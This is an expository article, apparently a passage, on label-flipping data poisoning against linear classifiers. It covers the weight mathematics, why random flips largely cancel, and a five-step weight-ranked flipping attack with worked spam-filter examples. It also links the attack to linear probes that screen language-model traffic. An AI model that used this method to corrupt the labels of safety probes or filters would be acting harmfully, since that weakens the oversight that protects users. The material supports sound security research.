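# Label flipping aimed at a linear classifier's high-weight features

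## Linear classifiers and attacks on their training labels

Label flipping is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes the labels of some training examples, such as marking a spam message as legitimate or a legitimate one as spam, without changing the messages themselves. Training on the altered data produces a worse model. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which covers any attack that inserts or modifies training data. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is an early study of such attacks on one popular type of classifier, with spam filtering and intrusion detection as intended applications. Many later papers study which labels an attacker should change when they can change only a limited number.

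A linear classifier is little more than a list of weights, numbers that show how heavily it relies on each feature of the data. In weight-ranked flipping, an attacker who can read the weights finds the features that matter most and flips the labels of training examples that contain them. Most published attacks rank the training examples rather than the features, although the two rankings are related.

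### The parts of a linear classifier

Take a spam filter. It turns each message into a list of numbers, its features, written x. In the simplest scheme every word in the vocabulary has one feature, equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. Each training message also has a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter computes a score,

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

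and predicts spam if the score is positive and legitimate mail if it is negative. The number w_j is the weight of feature j. A word with a positive weight pushes a message towards the spam folder and a word with a negative weight pushes it towards the inbox. The bias b is a constant that the filter adds to every score, whatever the message contains. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more. Changing w turns the boundary; changing b only shifts it.

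The size of a weight shows how much a spam filter relies on a feature only if the features are on the same scale. If one feature is the message's length in bytes and the rest are zeros and ones, the weight on length will be tiny even if length decides most cases, because the filter multiplies that weight by a number in the thousands. Features that record whether a word is present avoid this problem because they are all zero or one, which makes spam a convenient example.

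The margin of an example is y·f(x). It is positive if the filter classifies the example correctly, and large if it does so confidently. At a score of 2.5, a spam message has a margin of 2.5 and a legitimate message has a margin of −2.5.

Linear classifiers are still in use. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) justifies studying them by noting that they perform well on many tasks. They are now also used in safeguards around large language models, in the form of linear probes, which are linear classifiers whose features are a language model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that uses a linear probe to screen all exchanges and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. In a trial on production traffic, the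 whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as a promising substitute for monitors that read text, which can add significant delay and computing expense. These two papers on probes are about misuse of language models, not poisoned labels, but a probe learns from labelled examples just as a spam filter does.

Results about support vector machines are somewhat relevant beyond the spam filters of the 2000s, because an infinitely wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves during training like a support vector machine working on transformed features. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this earlier result to calculate exactly how many flipped labels such a network can withstand.

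### Three ways of learning the weights

The simplest way to get w from labelled data is the mean-difference rule:

w = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i,

where n is the number of training examples. Each spam message adds its features to the total and each legitimate message subtracts them. If the two classes are equally large, the result is half the difference between the average spam message and the average legitimate one. For word-presence features the arithmetic reduces to counting. Here are three words in an invented training set of 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages:

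| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 200 | 10 | +0.190 |
| meeting | 15 | 165 | −0.150 |
| today | 100 | 95 | +0.005 |

"Today" is common but nearly useless for classification, so its weight is close to zero. The rule does not set b. A usual choice puts the boundary halfway between the two class averages, which here gives b ≈ −0.014. A message with "prize" and "today" then scores about 0.18 and goes to the spam folder. One with "prize" and "meeting" scores about 0.03, just enough to be classified as spam.

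The mean-difference rule weights every example equally, whereas logistic regression gives much more weight to examples that the model gets confidently wrong than to those it gets confidently right. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and chooses w and b to minimise the sum of ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) over the training set, usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. *Iterative regularization in classification via hinge loss diagonal descent* (2022) gives the training step for losses of this kind. Each step adds to w a sum of terms y_i x_i, each scaled by the size of the loss's slope at that example's margin m_i. For the logistic loss, this factor is 1/(1 + e^(m_i)), which is 0.5 for an example on the boundary, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at a margin of −3.

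The support vector machine, or SVM, takes this further and ignores some examples altogether. In the formulation that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, use for their attacks, it solves

minimise over w and b: ½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)).

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero when an example's margin is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1, so a margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6 and a margin of −2.5 gives a loss of 3.5. The other term penalises large weights. C sets how much the hinge loss counts relative to this penalty. A large C favours fitting difficult examples, even if that takes large weights. Reducing C keeps the weights smaller but allows more training errors.

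This is the primal problem. The same solution comes out of a dual problem, which has one unknown for each training example instead of one for each feature:

minimise over α: ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j) − Σ_i α_i, subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C and Σ_i α_i y_i = 0.

The unknowns α_i are called multipliers, and they give the weights directly:

w = Σ α_i y_i x_i.

So α_i measures how much say example i has in the finished classifier, and no example can have more than C. The names for the resulting kinds of training point appear in Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, along with the conditions that separate them:

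| Training point | Multiplier | Margin | Contribution to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve point | α = 0 | above 1 | none |
| Margin support vector | 0 < α < C | exactly 1 | α·y·x |
| Error vector | α = C | below 1 | C·y·x, the maximum |

Margin support vectors and error vectors are both support vectors, so they help determine w. Reserve points do not, and deleting one from the training set would leave the SVM unchanged. The name "error vector" is slightly misleading, because a spam message with a margin of 0.4 is an error vector even though it is on the correct side of the boundary.

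All three methods build w as a sum of terms y_i x_i with non-negative coefficients. The coefficient is 1/n under the mean-difference rule and α_i in the SVM. In logistic regression with the penalty above, it is 1/(1 + e^(m_i)) divided by 2λ. The methods differ only in how much weight they give each example, and this difference disappears if the penalty on the weights is strong enough. In an SVM with equal classes, if C is small enough, no example reaches a margin of 1, so every α_i equals C and w points in the same direction as under the mean-difference rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why this happens more generally. Under a very strong penalty, the weights shrink almost to zero and point in the direction in which the training loss initially falls fastest as they move away from zero. A different loss changes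 the size of the weights but not their direction. The paper derives this result for ridge regression and the hinge loss, and presents it as likely for other well-behaved losses.

LinearSVC, the fast linear SVM in the Python library scikit-learn, uses a squared hinge loss, according to scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* page. Squaring the loss removes the ceiling of C on each example's coefficient, so the coefficient keeps growing the further the example falls on the wrong side. A flipped label on a confidently classified message can therefore influence LinearSVC more than the textbook SVM with the same C.

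### What the attacker can read and change

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows, what they can alter and what they want. The usual threat model for label flipping comes from Xiao and colleagues. Their attacker wants to maximise the classifier's error and can change up to L training labels, with each flip counting equally towards the limit, but cannot change the features. L is the flip budget, which other papers often state as a share of the training set, so a budget of 5% on 10,000 messages allows 500 flips. Finding the best set of flips is a hard optimisation problem, so practical attacks approximate it, and weight-ranked flipping is one of the approximations that need less computation.

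An attacker who can only flip labels is restricted to the messages already in the training set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to just 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, but that attacker wrote the messages. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the attacker put many words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter would learn from as spam.

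Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. Xiao and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training data, to measure the worst case. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack with this much knowledge white-box in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Pure weight-ranked flipping is close to white-box, because the attacker has to see the model's weights and the features and current label of each training example.

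An attacker who cannot read the weights can train a surrogate model on similar data and read its weights instead. Biggio and colleagues concede that it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the victim's training data, and suggest using a substitute set drawn from the same distribution. Random flipping, in which the attacker picks labels uniformly at random, requires no knowledge, so it is the natural baseline. If knowing the weights helps the attacker, flips ranked using them should do more damage than the same number of random flips.

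*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies distributed training, in which many workers send examples to a central server. It limits both the fraction of each batch that a malicious worker supplies and the fraction of those labels the worker may flip, whereas a single budget would combine the two. A worker who supplies 20% of the data and flips a quarter of those labels corrupts 5% of the data overall. The separate limits matter for weight-ranked flipping because the examples with the most important features may well belong to other workers. However, this attacker is unusually strong in that it sees the model's parameters throughout training and chooses new flips on every pass, while someone who tampers with a stored dataset gets one attempt before training begins.

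An attack's success is measured by the classifier's error on clean test data, meaning held-out examples whose labels the attacker has not changed. Training accuracy is a poor guide because a filter that fits the flipped labels well looks accurate on the poisoned set but does badly on real mail.

### How outsiders reach the labels

Spam filters are the best-documented case, because they collect labels from the public. *The War Against Spam*, an early account by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail learned from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", partly through a method that included logistic regression. The engineers also complained that many users hardly ever clicked. An attacker can exploit this, since a few busy accounts can supply a large share of the labels when few other users click.

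*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives good evidence that spammers attack training labels at scale. It reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and it counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Gmail's defences at the time included a large linear classifier alongside a deep-learning one. The post does not report how far any of these attempts moved the filter, and it gives no evidence that the spammers chose messages by looking at weights. They may have had more power than the standard threat model assumes, because a spammer can write the message as well as mislabel it.

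Xiao and colleagues list other ways an attacker could tamper with training labels. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or correct its classifications. Researchers building classifiers to spot "crowdturfing" sites, which hire people to run spam campaigns, took training data from those sites, whose administrators could pollute it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) notes that crowd-sourced labelling and knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, both give a third party control over the labels but not the data. Gupta and colleagues add that label errors are common, particularly in labels from external sources, so a few deliberate ones may not stand out.

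Distributed training gives attackers the most control over labels. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Goldblum and colleagues note that participants have complete control over the data and labels on their own device, and the central server never sees either. However, an attacker sees only a small part of the training data, which makes it harder to work out which flips would do the most harm.

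### Three meanings of "targeted"

The literature on label flipping uses "targeted" in several senses, so two attacks described that way may have little in common. Weight-ranked flipping is targeted in that the attacker chooses the labels deliberately instead of at random, but it is also indiscriminate because its goal is to raise the error over the whole test set. In NIST's terms, it is an availability attack. NIST reserves "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs.

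Gupta and colleagues use "targeted" in NIST's sense. Their example is a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves the applicant's own loan. Such an attack can require very few label flips. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, they found a "0" that a linear classifier could read as a "4" after a change to just two training labels. Such figures don't measure how many flips it takes to wreck a classifier's overall accuracy, and a reader who confuses the two goals will badly underestimate the number an indiscriminate attack needs.

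In federated learning, "targeted" often refers to classes. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence paper, describes malicious participants who flip labels on their own data to lower the shared model's accuracy on the classes they target. With only two classes, such an attack flips labels in one direction. Gmail's spammers did this when they relabelled spam as legitimate. They had no reason to make the filter reject people's real mail as well, since that would soon have drawn attention.

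In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's own usage, a targeted attack steers the model towards a set of weights that the attacker picked in advance.

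## What a flipped label does to the weights, and why random flips mostly cancel

Under the mean-difference rule, each training example adds y_i x_i/n to the weights. Flipping its label reverses the sign of that term, so the weight of feature j changes by

Δw_j = −2 y_i x_ij / n.

A word that the message does not contain has x_ij = 0, so its weight stays the same. In the invented training set of 1,000 messages, suppose an attacker relabels one spam message as legitimate, and that message contains "prize" and "today" but not "meeting". The weight of every word in the message falls by 0.002. The weight of "prize" drops about 1%, from 0.190 to 0.188, and the weight of "today" drops 40%, from 0.005 to 0.003, while the weight of "meeting" stays at −0.150.

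Leaving the bias aside, the flip also changes the score of any other message x by −2 y_i (x_i·x)/n. For word-presence features, x_i·x is the number of words the two messages share, so flipping a spam message's label lowers the scores of messages that share words with it and doesn't affect the rest.

### One flip in logistic regression

Logistic regression reaches its weights through many small training steps, so it is easiest to look at a single step first. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi number the classes 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, and treat the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Their formula for one example's contribution to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, is

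(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability of class 1. At any given w, the label affects only the y in this expression. Changing y from 1 to 0 adds exactly x to the gradient, and changing it from 0 to 1 subtracts exactly x. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so relabelling a spam message as legitimate pushes down the weights of the words in it.

Flipping a label changes the example's gradient by ±x, however confident the model is. If the filter gives a spam message a 95% probability of being spam, the coefficient on x is −0.05 with the correct label and 0.95 with the flipped one. For a message on the decision boundary, it goes from −0.5 to 0.5. The difference is 1 in both cases, but after the flip the confidently classified message pushes the weights almost twice as hard in the wrong direction.

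Once the weight of "prize" falls, later training steps push it part of the way back up, because other spam messages containing "prize" now have smaller margins and therefore larger coefficients. These messages also raise the weights of their other words, such as "winner", so a flip can change the weights of words that were not in the flipped message. This cannot happen under the mean-difference rule, where every example's coefficient is fixed at 1/n.

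### Random flips shrink the weights without turning them

Now suppose that each label flips independently with probability ρ. The expected value of example i's label is (1 − ρ)y_i + ρ(−y_i) = (1 − 2ρ)y_i. The mean-difference rule simply averages terms in y_i, so the expected weight vector is

E[w after flips] = (1 − 2ρ) w.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) use this result in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* to explain why the rule tolerates random label errors. Counting messages gives the same answer. If 10% of labels flip, then on average 20 of the 200 spam messages containing "prize" are relabelled as legitimate and one of the 10 legitimate ones is relabelled as spam. That leaves 181 labelled as spam and 29 as legitimate, so the weight is 0.152, or 80% of the original 0.190.

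| Word | Weight, correct labels | Expected weight, 10% flipped | Expected weight, 40% flipped | Standard deviation at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | +0.190 | +0.152 | +0.038 | 0.014 |
| meeting | −0.150 | −0.120 | −0.030 | 0.013 |
| today | +0.005 | +0.004 | +0.001 | 0.014 |

"Today" appears in almost as many legitimate messages as spam messages, so flips from spam to legitimate nearly offset flips from legitimate to spam. They don't for "prize", which loses most of its weight at a flip rate ρ of 40%. But every other weight shrinks in the same proportion, so the expected weight vector keeps its direction until it reaches zero at ρ = ½, and it reverses at higher flip rates.

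The boundary stays in the same place only if the bias shrinks by the same factor as the weights. With correct labels, the weights contributed 0.040 to the score of a message containing "prize" and "meeting", and the bias of −0.014 brought the score to 0.026, so the message went to the spam folder. At a flip rate of 40%, the weights contribute only 0.008. If the bias is still −0.014, the score is negative and the message goes to the inbox. If the filter recomputes the bias from the flipped data, the bias becomes about −0.003 and the message still goes to the spam folder.

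Recomputing the bias as the halfway point between the class averages works when the classes are equally large but fails badly when they are not. For example, with 900 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, flipping 20% of the labels in each class leaves 260 messages labelled "spam", 180 of them legitimate, so the average of that group looks much more like legitimate mail. The difference between the two averages still points in the same direction, but the halfway point moves towards the legitimate side and more real mail goes to the spam folder. One-sided flips, like those of Gmail's spammers, also move the halfway point. If random flips affect only spam, it moves towards the spam average and more spam reaches the inbox.

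Simulations in *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) support the argument for the case of equal classes. Support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear discriminant analysis all performed well with up to 30% of the training labels wrong. Linear discriminant analysis is related to the mean-difference rule but allows for correlated features. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, note that a version of it also tolerates different flip rates in the two classes. The boundary in that version passes through the average of the whole training set, which doesn't depend on the labels.

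### What the average hides

The factor 1 − 2ρ gives the average over all possible sets of flips, but a real training set contains only one of those sets. If c_j messages contain word j, random flips give its weight a standard deviation of 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)c_j)/n. The last column of the table shows the result. At a flip rate of 40%, "prize" has an expected weight of 0.038 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so its weight will almost certainly stay positive. "Today" has an expected weight of 0.001 and about the same standard deviation, so its weight is almost as likely to end up negative as positive. One such word has little effect, but a filter may have thousands, and each adds a small random error to the score of every message that contains it.

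A simple model shows how these errors add up. Suppose that two equally large classes have averages μ and −μ, and that each of p features varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. After random flips, the mean-difference rule learns roughly (1 − 2ρ)μ plus a random error with variance 1/n in each feature. That error is just as large when all the labels are correct, because reversing the sign of symmetric noise does not change its spread. So the flips shrink the signal and leave the noise alone. The accuracy on clean test data is approximately

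Φ( (1 − 2ρ)‖μ‖² / √((1 − 2ρ)²‖μ‖² + p/n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p/n is close to zero, the factor 1 − 2ρ cancels and the flips do no harm. If p/n is large, it does not cancel.

Random flips therefore need many features per training example to do much damage. Here are the formula's predictions for 400 training samples when the best possible classifier is 93% accurate (‖μ‖ = 1.5):

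| Features | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 300 | 90% | 86% | 69% |

These are calculations for the mean-difference rule, not measurements.

El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a similar result for ridge classification, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the weights. When both classes have the same flip rate ρ, the average score is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, but one part of its variance does not shrink and vanishes only when examples greatly outnumber features. They also ran tests on Amazon product reviews, with 1,600 training samples and 400 features. Flipping 40% of the labels in each class reduced accuracy from 79–84%, depending on the product category, to 67–73%.

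That is a fairly modest loss for so many wrong labels, and reweighting the labels using the flip rates and class sizes avoided much of it, with accuracy between 76% and 82% on the same flipped data. Balance between the classes also mattered a great deal. When the flip rate in the positive class, which made up 70% of the data, rose from 40% to 50%, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to between 55% and 58%.

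### Why the hinge loss breaks the cancellation

More data removes the random error, but some classifiers still lose accuracy. Manwani and Sastry call a learning method noise-tolerant if training on randomly flipped labels gives the same accuracy on clean data as training on correct ones. They prove that least squares is noise-tolerant for linear classifiers. Its solution depends on the labels only through the average of y·x, so random flips multiply the weights and the bias by 1 − 2ρ, as under the mean-difference rule.

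Manwani and Sastry show that the hinge loss does not have this property, using three training points on a line. The points at 5 and 10 are negative and the point at 11 is positive. With correct labels, minimising the hinge loss puts the boundary at about 10.4 and classifies all three points correctly. With a flip rate of 30%, the boundary moves to 8, which misclassifies the point at 10. The calculation uses the expected loss, which is equivalent to having unlimited noisy copies of each point, so the error does not come from an unlucky set of flips.

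The point at 5 is far from the boundary and easy to classify, but flipping its label distorts the classifier because the hinge loss keeps growing as a mistake gets larger and stays at zero for any margin above 1. Giving the points at 10 and 11 margins of 1 requires a slope of 2 and a boundary at 10.5, so the point at 5 scores −11. Its hinge loss is zero with the correct label and 12 with a flipped one. At a flip rate of 30%, it therefore adds 3.6 to the expected loss, while the other two points together add only 1.2. A slope of 1/3 and a boundary at 8 reduce the total from 4.8 to about 2.5, even though the point at 10 is now on the wrong side.

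The mean-difference rule avoids this because it rewards such margins. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that it minimises what they call the unhinged loss, plus a penalty on the weights. The unhinged loss is 1 − m for an example with margin m, which is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. When an example is confidently classified, a correct label lowers the loss by as much as a wrong label raises it, so the two can offset each other.

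### Which losses tolerate random flips

If ℓ(m) is the loss at margin m, a flipped label changes it to ℓ(−m), so the expected loss under random flips is (1 − ρ)ℓ(m) + ρℓ(−m). Suppose that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equals the same constant K. The expected loss is then

(1 − 2ρ) ℓ(m) + ρK,

which has the same minimum as the original loss whenever ρ is below one half. The unhinged loss meets this condition, since (1 − m) + (1 + m) = 2. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, apart from changes of scale and added constants, it is the only convex loss that does. A convex loss is one whose graph never curves downwards, which makes it much easier to minimise.

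An example's hinge losses under the two possible labels sum to 2 when its margin m is between −1 and 1, and to 1 + |m| otherwise. Cancellation is therefore exact for an SVM if no training example scores above 1 or below −1. This happens when C is small enough for the SVM to coincide with the mean-difference rule. For an SVM without a bias, van Rooyen and colleagues' condition is C ≤ 1/(nR²), where n is the number of training examples and R is the length of the longest feature vector. With 1,000 messages and at most 100 different words in a message, C would have to be 0.00001 or less, whereas scikit-learn's default is 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so somewhat larger values may also work. An SVM with ordinary settings has no such guarantee.

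Logistic regression is a partial exception. Its loss satisfies ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, so random flips at rate ρ add exactly ρm to the expected loss of an example with margin m. Equivalently, a flip changes the gradient by ±x regardless of the current weights. The added term pulls the weights back along the mean-difference direction. If the clean weight vector already points that way, the flips only shorten it. Otherwise, they may also change its direction. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) studies the family of losses for which ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m) is linear and finds that they are approximately robust, to a degree that depends on the data. On Manwani and Sastry's three points, with the slope fixed at 1, a flip rate of 30% moves the logistic boundary from 10.5 to 9.9, just far enough to misclassify the point at 10.

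The error can be higher than one point in three. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate a theorem they published in 2010. For any flip rate above zero and below one half, and any loss in a class that includes the logistic loss, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly but on which minimising the loss under random flips gives an error of 50%. Such a dataset needs only three distinct points. The theorem requires a smooth loss, so it does not cover the hinge loss, which has a corner. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested the hinge loss on a dataset of this type, using 800 training examples and almost no penalty on the weights. Its average error was 15% at a flip rate of 10% and 42% at a flip rate of 40%, while the unhinged loss made no errors at either rate. However, these classifiers had no bias term, and adding one makes the dataset trivial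 to classify. Manwani and Sastry's example includes a bias, so it is better evidence about ordinary SVMs.

Real data fall between these extremes. Manwani and Sastry trained classifiers to separate one species of iris from two others using four measurements of each flower. At a flip rate of 30%, the accuracy of an SVM with C = 1,000 fell from 98.7% to 83.7%, and that of logistic regression fell from 98.7% to 90.1%. Least squares started lower, at 92.7%, but lost less than three percentage points. They tested all three methods with the same four features and the same flip rates, so much of the SVM's larger drop in accuracy probably comes from the hinge loss and the large C.

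The effects of contamination can cancel even when C is large. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) studies SVMs that allow no training errors, in the limit where features vastly outnumber examples. Contaminating both classes symmetrically reduces the margin but leaves the limiting decision function unchanged, whereas contaminating one class shifts the bias. The proof assumes that the outliers lie in directions unrelated to the difference between the classes. A mislabelled spam message usually differs from legitimate mail in the same way other spam does, so the result is only weak evidence about flipped labels.

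A classifier can tolerate random flips and still be inaccurate. Long and Servedio construct a separable dataset on which the mean-difference rule, without a bias term, misclassifies half of the examples even when every label is correct. Random flips don't make the classifier less accurate on this dataset because it is already no better than guessing.

Counting errors directly would avoid both problems in principle. If labels are flipped at random at rate ρ, a classifier that is wrong on a fraction e of clean examples disagrees with a fraction ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e of the resulting labels, so the classifier with the fewest true errors also has the fewest expected disagreements. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this to explain why learning is still possible. However, it takes more data. At a flip rate of 40%, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 20%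 disagree with 41% and 44% of the labels, and telling them apart takes about 25 times as many examples as it would with correct labels. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is also computationally hard in general. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that some smoother substitutes for the error count, such as the sigmoid loss, also tolerate random flips, but they are not convex.

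All of these results depend on the labels open to corruption being chosen at random. In a model called malicious classification noise, the examples are still chosen at random, but an adversary decides whether to mislabel each one. Diochnos shows that a learner that minimises training errors needs no more data under this noise than under purely random flips. A poisoner can also choose the examples, and the same chapter gives a simple case in which a fairly modest amount of poisoning ruins that learner's classifier.

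## Choosing labels by ranking features by weight

Random flips do little to a word's weight because most of them miss the messages that contain the word, and some of the rest push the weight back up. An attacker who knows the weights can avoid both kinds of waste. Weight-ranked flipping takes five steps:

1. Read the weights w from the victim's model, or train a surrogate model and read its weights.
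2. Put the weights on one scale by multiplying each w_j by the standard deviation of feature j.
3. Let T be the set of features with the largest rescaled weights, ignoring their signs.
4. Give every training example the score s_i = y_i Σ_{j in T} w_j x_ij.
5. Flip the labels with the highest scores until the flip budget runs out.

If T contains only "prize", which has a weight of 0.190, a spam message containing the word scores 0.190 and a legitimate message containing it scores −0.190. Flipping the legitimate message would raise the weight of "prize" and help the filter, so the attacker does not flip messages with negative scores.

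The rescaling matters only for choosing T, because the product w_j x_ij is the same in any unit. For example, measuring a message's length in kilobytes instead of bytes divides the feature by 1,000 and multiplies its weight by 1,000. Many filters also subtract each feature's average before training. This shifts all the spam scores by one constant and all the legitimate scores by its opposite, so it can change how many flips fall in each class but not the order within a class.

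A surrogate's weights need only be roughly proportional to the victim's, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Wang and Chaudhuri note in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) that attackers can often reverse-engineer a model's parameters. According to Goldblum and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that a different attack, a gradient-based search for labels to flip, works against linear models the attacker cannot read.

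### What the score measures

Under the mean-difference rule, flipping example i changes w_j by −2y_i x_ij/n. Multiplying each change by the original weight and adding up over T gives −2s_i/n. If F is the set of flipped examples and w′ is the new weight vector, then

Σ_{j in T} w_j w′_j = Σ_{j in T} w_j² − (2/n) Σ_{i in F} s_i.

The left-hand side measures how much of the original weight remains on the chosen features. Each flip reduces it by an amount that does not depend on the other flips, so the attacker can reduce it as far as the budget allows by flipping the labels with the highest scores, without searching through combinations.

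The same equation gives the advantage of ranking over random flipping. The average score across the training set is Σ_{j in T} w_j², so a random flip removes (2/n) Σ_{j in T} w_j² on average, which is 2/n of the original total. Flipping examples that score three times the average removes three times as much per flip, but ranking gains almost nothing when all the examples have about the same score.

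When T contains every feature, 2s_i/n is also the amount by which the flip lowers the average margin on the training messages, ignoring the bias. But the attacker wants errors, and lowering the average margin may not cause any. A message with a margin of 3 can lose 2 and still be classified correctly. The ranking is therefore optimal only for lowering the average margin, which is a proxy for the attacker's goal, and only under the mean-difference rule.

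### Ranking by every feature is ranking by confidence

If T holds every feature, the sum in the score is w·x_i, which is f(x_i) − b. The score becomes

s_i = y_i f(x_i) − y_i b,

the example's margin apart from the bias term. Within each class the order is exactly the order of the margins. Between the classes, the bias shifts spam scores by −b and legitimate scores by +b, which hardly matters in the 1,000-message example, where b is −0.014. So the method becomes "flip the most confidently classified examples first".

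*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes a "farfirst" attack, which flips the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary of an SVM trained on correct labels, and a "nearest" attack, which flips those closest to it. An example's distance from the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, so ranking correctly classified examples by distance gives the same order as ranking them by margin. The two rankings differ for misclassified examples. A legitimate message deep in the spam region is far from the boundary but has a large negative margin, and flipping its label to spam would make the label match the filter's existing prediction.

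With a small T, feature ranking and confidence ranking can disagree. For example, a spam message might contain "prize" and "meeting". If T contains only "prize", the message scores 0.190, the same as any other spam message with that word. If T contains all the features, "meeting" lowers the score to 0.040. Flipping the label lowers the weight of "prize" by 0.002, as intended, but it also moves the weight of "meeting" from −0.150 to −0.152, which strengthens a valid signal. Only the full score accounts for this second change.

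When there are many features, a small T limits how much a training example can raise its own score. This happens because each example contributes to the weights used to score it. For word-presence features under the mean-difference rule, a message adds to its own score the number of T's words it contains, divided by n. With 1,000 messages and every feature in T, a message of 100 different words adds 0.1, more than half the weight of "prize". This favours long messages and has little to do with how a flip would affect new mail. With 20 features in T, the added amount cannot exceed 0.02.

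### One word, one hundred emails

Suppose a training set has 100 emails, 50 of them spam. Word A occurs in 30 spam emails and 5 legitimate ones, so its weight under the mean-difference rule is (30 − 5)/100 = 0.25.

| Labels flipped | Weight of A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| 10 at random | 0.20 (expected) |
| 10 spam emails containing A | 0.05 |
| 13 spam emails containing A | −0.01 |
| 50 at random | 0 (expected) |

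Ten random flips change the labels of, on average, 3 spam emails and 0.5 legitimate emails containing word A. The other six or seven flips fall on emails without the word. If an attacker instead flips the labels of ten spam emails with A, 20 emails with A remain labelled as spam and 15 are labelled as legitimate. The chance that ten random flips would all fall on spam emails with A is about one in 580,000.

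Each chosen flip lowers the weight by 0.02 and each random flip lowers it by 0.005 on average, so a chosen flip is four times as effective. For any word-presence feature, this ratio is 1/|w_j|. Bringing the weight to zero takes n|w_j|/2 chosen flips, which is 12.5 here. Random flipping takes n/2 flips for every feature.

A feature's weight can fall sharply without changing the error rate, though. Suppose A is the filter's only feature and the bias puts the boundary halfway between the class averages. The filter sends every email with A to the spam folder and everything else to the inbox, which is right for 75 of the 100 emails. Ten chosen flips reduce the weight by 80% but change no predictions, and the predictions are still the same after 12. The thirteenth flip makes the weight negative, which reverses every prediction and leaves 25 emails correctly classified.

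Larger models can behave the same way. In the two-class model from the discussion of random flips, with ‖μ‖ = 1.5 and far more examples than features, the top tenth of examples by score have an average score about 2.2 times the overall mean. Flipping their labels shrinks the weights to 57% of their original size, compared with 80% for random flips. But the chosen examples are symmetric around the direction of w, so the boundary does not turn, and accuracy stays at about 93% in both cases.

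The count of 13 also depends on how the filter computes its weights. Thirteen one-sided flips leave the two labelled classes unequal, at 37 and 63 emails. If the filter subtracted the average legitimate email from the average spam email, instead of summing y_i x_i over the whole set, it would take 20 flips to make the weight of A negative. Neither count applies to an SVM, because it recalculates its multipliers when it retrains.

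### A second word

Now add word B, which occurs in 20 spam emails and 2 legitimate ones and so has a weight of 0.18. Assume that no legitimate email contains both words. Spam emails with both score 0.43, those with only A score 0.25 and those with only B score 0.18. The attacker flips the highest scores first, and the filter recomputes its bias from the altered labels. The results depend on how many spam emails contain both words:

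| Spam emails with both words | Weight of A after 10 flips | Weight of B after 10 flips | Emails correct before | Correct after 10 flips | Correct after 13 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 93 | 68 | 68 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 88 | 88 | 68 |
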